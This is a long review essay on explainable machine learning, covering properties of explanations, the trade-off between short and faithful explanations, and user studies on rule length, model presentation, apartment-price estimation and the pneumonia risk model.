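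| Content | Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" or "what if?" | The loan would have followed with $8,000 less debt |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How understandable the features and their interactions are | "Late payments" instead of a coded index |
| Presentation | Compactness | Size | One reason instead of five |
| Presentation | Composition | Format and organization | A table, a chart or a letter |
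| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty | A margin of error for the score |
| User | Context | Relevance to the user's needs and expertise | Advice for the applicant, weights for the engineer |
| User | Coherence | Agreement with what people know and believe | Late payments lower the score, as most people expect |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or correct it | A form for trying out other figures |

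Researchers still use the list to choose their tests. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of classifiers for time-series data, uses it to evaluate explanations for correctness, completeness and continuity, among other properties.

Nauta and colleagues doubt that any method can do well on all twelve properties. Coherence and correctness, for example, can conflict when a model has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. They cite a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow is faithful, but anyone who expects the model to rely on the animal would find a map of the animal's face more plausible, even though it would misdescribe the model. The classifier is at fault here, and fixing it would remove the conflict.

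They also suggest that completeness and compactness might be "diametrical opposites", which is too strong as a general rule. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that a linear model with a few understandable features is faithful, simple and general all at once. The loan model's six numbers completely and exactly describe how it scores every applicant.

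### When a short explanation must be wrong

These properties conflict when a model's behaviour is too complicated for any short description. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a version of this using description length. If an explanation is a procedure for producing outputs, and its shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, then the two give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program could not be that much longer.

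The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input that never occurs in practice. It also depends on how complicated the model's behaviour is, and a large model can behave simply. If a network with millions of weights always gave the same answers as the bank's short rule list, the list would predict the network's outputs perfectly, though it would not describe the calculations inside the network. Neither the theorem nor Rudin's argument that explanations of a black box must be wrong applies to a counterfactual, which is not meant to reproduce the whole model.

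There are two ways to shorten a description of complicated behaviour. One is to leave things out, as the bank does when it mentions only debt and late payments. The shorter description can be perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete. The other is to describe everything approximately. The rule "the bank refuses anyone who owes more than $15,000" gives an answer for every applicant, but some of the answers are wrong. An applicant who owes $16,000, earns $60,000 and is otherwise average scores 64 and gets the loan. Kulesza and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that describing only part of a system's reasoning reduces completeness, while substituting a simpler model reduces soundness.

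So an explanation can be compact and either faithful or broad in coverage, but no explanation of a sufficiently complicated model can be all three. The effect of leaving something out also varies. In the loan model, leaving out years at the address hides 2 points. In the odd-or-even model from Yeh and colleagues, leaving out any one concept makes the rest useless for prediction.

### When the limit is attention

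Other conflicts exist only because people have limited time and patience. A computer could check an explanation with 500 contributions as easily as one with five, but the loan applicant would probably stop reading the longer one. Experiments are needed to show how length affects understanding, and Kulesza and colleagues ran an early one that varied faithfulness and completeness separately.

The researchers built a music recommender that found 15 people with similar taste among about 200,000 listeners, took artists from those people's favourites, and chose songs with a collection of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received up to eight recommendations, with explanations on paper. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups.

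| Group (faithfulness / completeness) | People | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Flowchart of the whole process | Understanding of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium / medium | 5 | One tree imitating the real ones | 10 | No | Mostly near the bottom |
| High / low | 4 | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst |
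| Low / high | 4 | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Second-best average |

The researchers asked each person why the system had chosen each song. They scored the person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the top four scores came from the group with the fullest explanations, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best.

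Completeness seemed to help more than faithfulness. People in the two high-completeness groups correctly mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups, and they made fewer mistakes about features. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. But the three lowest trust ratings came from people who had received the low-faithfulness, one-feature rules, and one of them couldn't understand why the sheets kept returning to loudness.

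Each group had only four or five people, so one unusual participant could have changed the order, and Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller explanations, since people earned points for describing how the system chose artists and only the high-completeness groups received the flowchart of that process. A researcher also sat beside the participants and questioned them after every song, so they had more reason to study the sheets than someone listening at home. The study is reasonable evidence that fuller explanations don't always overwhelm people, but it can't establish how full an explanation should be.

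It also shows that people may not take in information they are given. All 17 participants had a full list of the song features the recommender could use, but each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant had read the list several times before asking whether the system used lyrics.

Better presentation can ease this conflict. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with a concrete explanation of one recommendation and letting people open more abstract material when they want it. A bank could likewise show the counterfactual first, offer the five contributions on request and give an auditor the weights. Nauta and colleagues report a related proposal to make explanations correct and complete first, then adapt them to the reader. Neither approach would help much with a network whose behaviour has no short exact description, because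 the full explanation would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

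## Is a shorter explanation easier to understand?

Many researchers assume that a shorter explanation is easier to understand. In *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a rule set counts as more interpretable if it has fewer rules and fewer conditions in each, and the algorithm limits the total number of conditions. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which introduces a method for predicting the next event in a sequence, also uses the number of rules and conditions as a proxy for interpretability. Researchers can calculate these numbers without asking anyone to read the rules.

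The psychological case for brevity usually starts from working memory, where people hold information while they think. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that it holds about seven items. But one item can be a group of things, which psychologists call a chunk. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The nine letters become three chunks, so a limit of seven items isn't a limit of seven words or rules.

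Shortening an explanation can also make it less reliable. Some methods find a set of features whose values guarantee a model's output. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that these sets can be too large for people to understand, and describes work that replaces them with smaller sets, which make a different output unlikely but not impossible. Giving up the guarantee is worthwhile only if people understand the smaller set better. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim quote the researcher Pazzani, who complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand.

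### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Narayanan and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Google, tested the assumption with rules about imaginary aliens. A year later, nearly the same team extended the work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). In one domain, the rules described what an alien liked to eat. For example, one rule recommended dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm. In the other domain, the rules matched medicines to symptoms.

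Participants knew nothing about what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question concerned a different alien, and a list on the screen showed which foods belonged to categories such as grains. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one aspect at a time, but modeled them on what a learning algorithm might produce.

Participants in the 2018 study did only a verification task, checking whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. The 2019 study added two tasks. In the simulation task, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one circumstance would affect the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation. The researchers recruited 600 people online for the first study and 900 for the second, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. The analysis included only people who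 passed the practice questions and didn't pause for minutes during a question, which left 452 in the first study and 367 in the second.

The table shows how many seconds each change added for people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
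| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | +15.3 | +11.8 | +7.9 | +13.0 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Every kind of complexity slowed people down, but by different amounts. In the 2019 study, new concepts and naming them each had a statistically significant effect in both domains, recipes and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The number of lines and terms had a significant effect in only one domain. Lage and colleagues say it was recipes, but their published p-values indicate it was medicines.

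Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people most, followed by length and then repetition. Their figures support this order, since going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds and going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The 2018 figures are less clear, because eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds, slightly less than four extra concepts did in the recipe domain but considerably more than they did in the medicine domain. The time added per line also fell by about two thirds between the two studies, so a designer can't treat either figure as a constant.

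Accuracy changed much less. In 2018, people answering questions about medicines made slightly more mistakes with more lines and slightly fewer with more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether new concepts force people to concentrate. In 2019, no change to the rules significantly affected accuracy, probably because people took extra time. Lage and colleagues expect that people would make more mistakes under a time limit.

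People also disliked long rule sets. In 2018, eight extra lines lowered the average rating by 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. In 2019, eight extra lines raised difficulty ratings by 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings may partly reflect pay, since someone who finishes an online task sooner earns more per hour.

The task made more difference than the length of the explanation. In the 2019 experiment on length, participants rated counterfactual questions one point harder than simulation questions and took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. Their odds of answering correctly were also lower on counterfactual questions, at about a quarter of the odds on simulation questions when the questions were about medicines and less than a fifth when they were about recipes.

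### The cost of a new name

People took 8 to 15 seconds longer when recurring concepts in a rule set had names, although the researchers had expected names to save time. In one of their examples, a rule set can repeat the condition "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applies, or define it once as "windy" and use that word afterwards. Naming makes the later rules shorter, and it shortens the whole text if the phrase recurs often enough.

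Part of the delay comes from the extra lines needed to define each name. The 2018 rule sets contained three concepts on average, and at 3.8 seconds per line, their definitions would account for about 11 of the 15 seconds in the recipe domain. But at the 2019 rate for medicines, three definitions would account for fewer than 4 of the 13 seconds. A reader can skip an ordinary line if it is irrelevant to the question, but participants needed every definition to reach the answer. They had to find the definition, work out whether it applied, and then look for the rule that used the name.

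Participants also had no chance to get used to the names, because each question was about a new alien. The letters CIA work as a single chunk only for someone who has heard of the CIA. Similarly, a bank could define "overstretched" as owing more than $15,000 or having more than two late payments. A loan officer who used the word every day would probably read rules containing it quickly, but an applicant who saw it once in a refusal letter would have to go back to the definition. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity matters, and they cite an earlier experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

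A very short description can still be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which directions tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. This may be the shortest description of the route, but a list of street names would be easier to follow.

### One path or the whole model

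The effect of a decision tree's size depends on how much of the tree a person needs. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 98 questions about small trees to 69 data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists. When people rated eleven whole trees, the number of leaves (final answers) in a tree correlated very strongly with its rated difficulty (0.97). This supports using the number of leaves as a proxy for how difficult a small tree looks.

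When people used the trees, however, the most important factor was how far down they had to go to find the answer. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions about trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of branches at each split. Going one step further down significantly increased the time people took to classify a case in 13 of 18 comparisons. Lipton distinguishes the same two kinds of difficulty in his two versions of simulatability, one based on a model's size and the other on the computation needed to use it. The trees in the survey had at most 20 nodes, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large trees.

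Counting a model's rules can also mislead when many rules apply to the same case at once and the prediction is the sum of their contributions. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that produce such models and finds that each rule is readable but that predictions can take a lot of work to trace. Two rules about the same feature may apply together and push in opposite directions, so neither rule alone shows the feature's overall effect on the prediction. This finding comes from analyzing the models, not from testing people, but it suggests a limit to the Harvard finding that repetition matters little. A reader of the alien rules could look for the one rule that applied and ignore the rest, which isn't possible when all the active rules have to be added up.

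The format of an explanation also affects how easy it is to understand. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared four ways of presenting credit-scoring models in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified applicants, checked statements about a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry, than with trees or either of two kinds of rules. Most also found the tables easiest to use. Larger models generally led to slower and less accurate answers, although Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

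In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, presentation mattered about as much as size. People compared pairs of decision trees on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.9 points, a diagram to plain text by 2.3, and meaningful feature names to random ones by 1.5.

### When people prefer the longer explanation

Other studies have found that people sometimes judge larger models to be more understandable. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of trees and rule sets and asked which they understood better. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students preferred smaller models for prescribing contact lenses but larger ones for assessing labour contracts, a subject they were expected to know more about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps helped students follow the decision when they already understood the subject.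 The students gave opinions without having to use the models, so they may have overestimated their understanding. But in the music-recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received fuller explanations also had more accurate mental models.

Experts can also reject an explanation for being too short. Kononenko (1993) found that doctors objected to brief rules learned by a decision-tree algorithm. They preferred an explanation that weighted every feature and grouped the features by whether they supported or opposed the diagnosis.

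Fürnkranz and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to researchers studying different things, and distinguish three aspects of interpretability. A model is syntactically interpretable if a person can follow and apply it. It is epistemically interpretable if it is consistent with what that person already knows. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but it contradicts what people know about weather. A model is pragmatically interpretable if it serves the person's purpose. The prediction that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is simple and fits experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a weather forecast.

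They go too far in arguing that each aspect depends on the one before, so a model that conflicts with a person's knowledge has little practical value to that person. Lipton's pneumonia model conflicted with what doctors know about asthma, and that conflict was the most useful thing for a hospital to find out when deciding whether to use the model.

Most studies that favour short models tested the syntactic aspect. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility, meaning how willing people are to accept a rule as an explanation. They gave online participants pairs of rules, one long and one short, that applied to similar numbers of cases. For example, one short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer rule in that pair listed broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and brown spores. The 258 participants made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs. The table gives the correlation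 between a rule's length and its plausibility, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means people always favoured longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant, and both favoured longer rules. The mushroom result is less certain than 250 judgments would normally make it, because they cover only ten pairs and the analysis treats several judgments by the same person as separate evidence. Participants showed no preference for short rules in any of the four subjects.

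A longer rule may convince people because it gives a fuller picture. Michalski distinguished between rules that separate categories and rules that describe one. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description of elephants would also include their size, ears and tusks.

People may also misunderstand the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so a reader might think a rule with more conditions covers more cases, when it covers fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with screening questions that people could answer correctly only if they read "and" in the logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, where the correlation was 0.28. The questions also excluded far more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the remaining participants may have been more careful in general.

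In most of these pairs, the longer rule was no more accurate than the shorter one. A company that wanted customers to accept its decisions could therefore make an explanation more convincing by adding conditions that don't improve the prediction.

### How general are the design rules?

Lage and colleagues think their results point to general principles for designing explanations. They counted 21 cases in which a change to the rules or the task had a significant effect in at least one domain. In 19 of these, the effect was clearly in the same direction in both domains, and in the other two the result for medicines or recipes was inconclusive. The trends were also similar across the three tasks, even though some tasks took much longer than others. This is good evidence that extra length and new concepts slow down people working through a set of rules, whatever the rules are about. Developers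 of rule-learning methods have tried to reduce overlap between rules, but Lage and colleagues suggest concentrating on length and new concepts instead.

The two domains were less different than they sound, however, because the questions had the same logical structure and layout, and the researchers mainly replaced foods with drugs. Using aliens also excluded the prior knowledge that seems to have made larger models attractive to the students assessing labour contracts. The consistent results therefore support rules about syntactic interpretability, but they do not show how length affects a doctor who already has views about the diagnosis. The three tasks may also have overlapped, since Lage and colleagues suspect that people began the verification and counterfactual questions by simulating the rules. And because more than half of the recruits in 2019 were left out of the analysis, the results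 describe people who were already fairly good at following rules.

Other kinds of explanation may show similar effects. Lage and colleagues cite experiments on apartment prices in which people found longer explanations harder to simulate. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) simulated a person who can perform only a limited number of mental operations. This simulated person predicted outputs better from feature attributions with few features, because each additional feature requires another multiplication and addition. The limits may be tighter when people must remember the rules, which participants in the alien experiments could always see. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, study people who learn rules to classify cases themselves, and look for a subset of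 the rules that teaches as much as possible without overloading them.

Recent user studies are closer to real decisions, but they rely heavily on ratings. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) asked participants to rate three presentations of a model's predictions about patients. Participants rated the raw rules as less interpretable than simplified versions. The paper infers that simplification need not make the content less accurate, but ratings of interpretability and usefulness can't establish that.

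*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested comprehension using a mathematical formula and three simplified rules for decisions about loans and fraud. Participants considered all three rules easier than the formula. But when asked how a condition affected the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time with every version, including the formula. The question may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The simplified rules also predicted less accurately than the formula, so the study showed a loss of accuracy more clearly than any gain in understanding.

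## Does an explanation that suits one task suit another?

All three tasks in the alien experiments only required people to follow the rules correctly. Someone who uses a model at work also has to decide whether to believe it, and an explanation that makes its outputs easy to predict may not help with that. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities, keeping the model's predictions the same and changing only how they presented the model.

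### Apartment prices

The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments, registered their hypotheses in advance, and asked participants to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants could always see eight facts about an apartment, including its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Most also had help from a linear model. The model used either two of the eight features or all of them, and the researchers either showed its coefficients (the weights) or hid them. The two-feature model was simple enough to work out mentally:

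price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model used the same three numbers and added a weight for each of the other features. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, people saw twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, although the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was fictional, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models predicted about $1.5 million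 for it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom.

The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The third, with 1,000 people, changed the procedure. The table gives the differences between groups in standard errors, so a figure above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant. A negative figure means the group named first had smaller errors or stayed closer to the model.

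| Outcome | Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Visible two-feature model and the other three | −12.1 | −10.4 | Not measured |
| Distance from the prediction, ordinary apartments | Visible two-feature model and hidden eight-feature model | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Distance from the prediction, three-bathroom apartment | Visible and hidden coefficients | −3.0 | −4.2 | −0.2 |

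People were much better at predicting the output of the two-feature model, when its coefficients were visible, than that of any other version. People who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model made the worst predictions of its output.

Participants did not follow the visible two-feature model any more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model's predictions were more accurate than their final estimates. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they didn't act on that confidence. That experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one, but the two later experiments had consistent results.

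The model's estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was much too high, and people who could see the coefficients corrected it less. On the real two-bathroom apartment, people with a model estimated the price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the coefficients did worse than those who didn't.

### Why did people miss the errors?

In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

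weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weights for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model did not differ significantly. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

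This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the large errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People had already priced the apartment themselves, so they were more likely to have noticed its odd layout. They also saw their own first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one, whereas participants in the earlier experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction. Participants who knew the coefficients guessed that prediction well, which may have anchored them to a price that was far too high. Those who could not see the coefficients apparently expected the model to allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

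The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and tested whether people were overlooking the layout. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Half saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated predictions. With the warning, this difference disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments and was no longer significant for an even stranger apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

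The researchers attribute the missed errors to information overload. The result fits that explanation, but such an explicit warning would help anyone who had overlooked the layout, whatever the reason. Two weights and a fixed deduction are also not much information, so "distraction" may be a better word. The fourth experiment shows that anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation, because nobody in it made one.

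All four experiments used laypeople and one kind of model. Participants with the two-feature model could also see six facts that it did not use, and may have thought it too crude to rely on.

### Interpretability as a latent property

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability is a latent property, which means it cannot be observed directly. Psychologists treat intelligence similarly and infer it from test scores. Designers can change things that may affect interpretability, such as the number of features, the visibility of the coefficients or the screen layout. Researchers can then measure its possible effects, such as how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow it and whether they notice mistakes. On this view, users' behaviour should determine what counts as interpretable, rather than the designer's intuition.

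Inferring one unobserved property from several measurements works best when the measurements rise and fall together, which they didn't in the first two apartment experiments. People predicted the output of the visible two-feature model best, but they corrected its largest error less often than they corrected the hidden models, so no single interpretability score can represent both results.

One could conclude, as Lipton does, that "interpretability" names several properties. One could also treat it as a single property and say that the coefficients helped people understand the model but distracted them from the apartment. The fourth experiment only partly supports the second view. Once the warning had drawn attention to the layout, people who saw the coefficients did as well as the others but no better, so any better understanding they had of the model didn't help them correct it. Whichever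 view is right, a designer can't test one effect and assume the others.

Even two measures of understanding can give different results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) studied heatmaps for time-series data and found that more people stated the model's rule correctly when the explanations were fully correct. But some people who accurately predicted the model's decisions still described its rule wrongly.

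### The same explanations on different tasks

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used housing prices for a different task. The researchers showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. Each explanation was a bar chart showing between 1 and 19 of the most important features.

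The number of features had no detectable effect on people's choices (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). This doesn't contradict the apartment experiments, because a person can calculate a model's output without knowing whether it is right. Also, Dinu and colleagues varied how many features the chart displayed, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many the model used.

The best type of explanation changed with the data. When every feature was numeric, people chose correctly 55% of the time with the weights of a simple linear model and 53% with SHAP. After the researchers added eight features, most of them categorical, people chose correctly 47% of the time with the weights and 70% with SHAP. But people shown charts of random numbers were right 60% of the time on this second dataset, perhaps because they picked whichever model had the smaller displayed error, which was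 correct in six of the ten examples. SHAP's advantage is therefore closer to 10 points than to 20.

Image explanations also vary in usefulness from task to task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested six attribution methods with 1,150 people. Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps, helped most when people had to discover that a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. People who saw its maps predicted the model's answers about 1.34 times as accurately as people who had learned without explanations. The ratio was 1.10 for a model that classified leaves and 0.90 for one that mislabeled everyday photographs, where none of the six methods helped. But each task used different images and a different model, so the difference in purpose may not have caused the drop.

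Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, provide a better comparison because they kept the model fixed for each dataset. They trained one small neural network to rate wines and another to classify mushrooms, then explained each with a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a mixture of the two. The 340 participants predicted the network's outputs, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. Participants also tried to reverse outputs by changing one feature. The table shows the largest differences in accuracy between the tree and the weights.

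| Task | Data | Decision tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output with the explanation on screen | Mushrooms | 79% | 66% |
| Predict the output from memory | Wine | 64% | 72% |
| Reverse the output | Wine | 27% | 44% |

People found trees harder to use from memory than to read, but those given weights predicted about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the tree worked well for mushrooms partly because the data was less linear and partly because the tree was slightly smaller.

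People did poorly when they used the tree to reverse the network's outputs, which shows that a task can also require a different kind of faithfulness. Both explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, which was enough for predicting most outputs. But people who used a tree tended to move a value only just past the tree's threshold. That reverses the tree's answer but may not reverse the network's, which may change at a different value.

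On both datasets, people were less accurate at reversing outputs than at predicting them. The alien experiments showed a similar gap between counterfactual questions and simulation. Part of the gap on these two datasets comes from guessing, because a guess between two outputs is right half the time.

Averaging across tasks can hide such differences. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) asked 271 people to predict, alter and check restaurant recommendations for groups. Neither text nor text with a chart improved their combined score. The researchers recommend examining each task separately, though they asked only two questions per task. They also describe a study by Radensky and colleagues in which global explanations, which cover the whole system, were best for spotting wrong recommendations, while global and local explanations together were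 more helpful for showing how to improve recommendations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses separate experiments for predicting outputs, anticipating the effect of changes, learning, and distrusting predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

### The pneumonia model

Visible coefficients can help people find errors when they inspect the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much weight their model put on bathrooms, and they acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box.

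The best-known example is the pneumonia model that Lipton cites, in which aggressive treatment made patients with asthma look low-risk. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a rule linking asthma to lower risk, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern.

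The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model that people can inspect one graph at a time. Forty-six graphs each show how one feature changes the risk score, and ten more show the effects of pairs of features. The model scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843. Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again and linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules from the 1990s had not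 revealed the problems with chest pain and heart disease.

The builders can remove or redraw a misleading graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes researchers and a physician doing this with the same model. They set the predicted risk for patients with asthma to average and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87.

The asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, while a doctor wants to know what would happen without that care.

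This case is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody gave a second team the same model without the graphs, and nobody knows how many faults the first team missed. The people who read the graphs were also specialists, unlike the people who priced apartments, and this difference may matter as much as the change of task.

### Four purposes

Faithfulness matters for all four purposes in the table, but each also has a requirement of its own.

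| Purpose | Typical question | What the explanation needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Where might the model go wrong? | Completeness across the model's behaviour |
| Contesting a decision | What decided my case, and what would reverse it? | Contrastivity, along with the facts the model used |
| Deciding whether to rely on an output | Is this output right? | Information that separates right outputs from wrong ones |
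| Scientific discovery | Is this pattern true of the world? | Patterns that hold beyond one model and dataset |

Engineers who are debugging a system don't know in advance where a fault will be, so a short explanation may omit the part they need. They also benefit from choosing what to look at. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a small study in which people looked for faults in programs that learn by trial and error. Those who could search for particular behaviour did better than those who watched a fixed set of highlights.

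American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and they often list the features with the largest SHAP or LIME values. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, show that such a list can be useless to someone who wants a different result. In one example, the applicant could not have reversed the refusal by changing any of the four features that SHAP ranked highest, but could have by changing monthly income or one other feature. They propose ranking features by the share of possible changes to each that would reverse the decision. In the loan example, late payments would score zero, because removing all three would not reverse the refusal.

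A letter that listed only features with high scores would omit the late payments, one of which might be somebody else's, and age, which an applicant would need to know about to complain of discrimination. Assigning blame may need another kind of explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which explanations of why the car did one thing instead of another did not improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

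Someone deciding whether to rely on an output needs to know whether it is correct, and an explanation can be faithful and complete without indicating that. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyzed two studies of people classifying text with AI help. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When they judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that people were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, while the explanations for product reviews added little to what people had already taken from the text. Even for fake reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the benefit may not have come from what the explanations revealed about the model.

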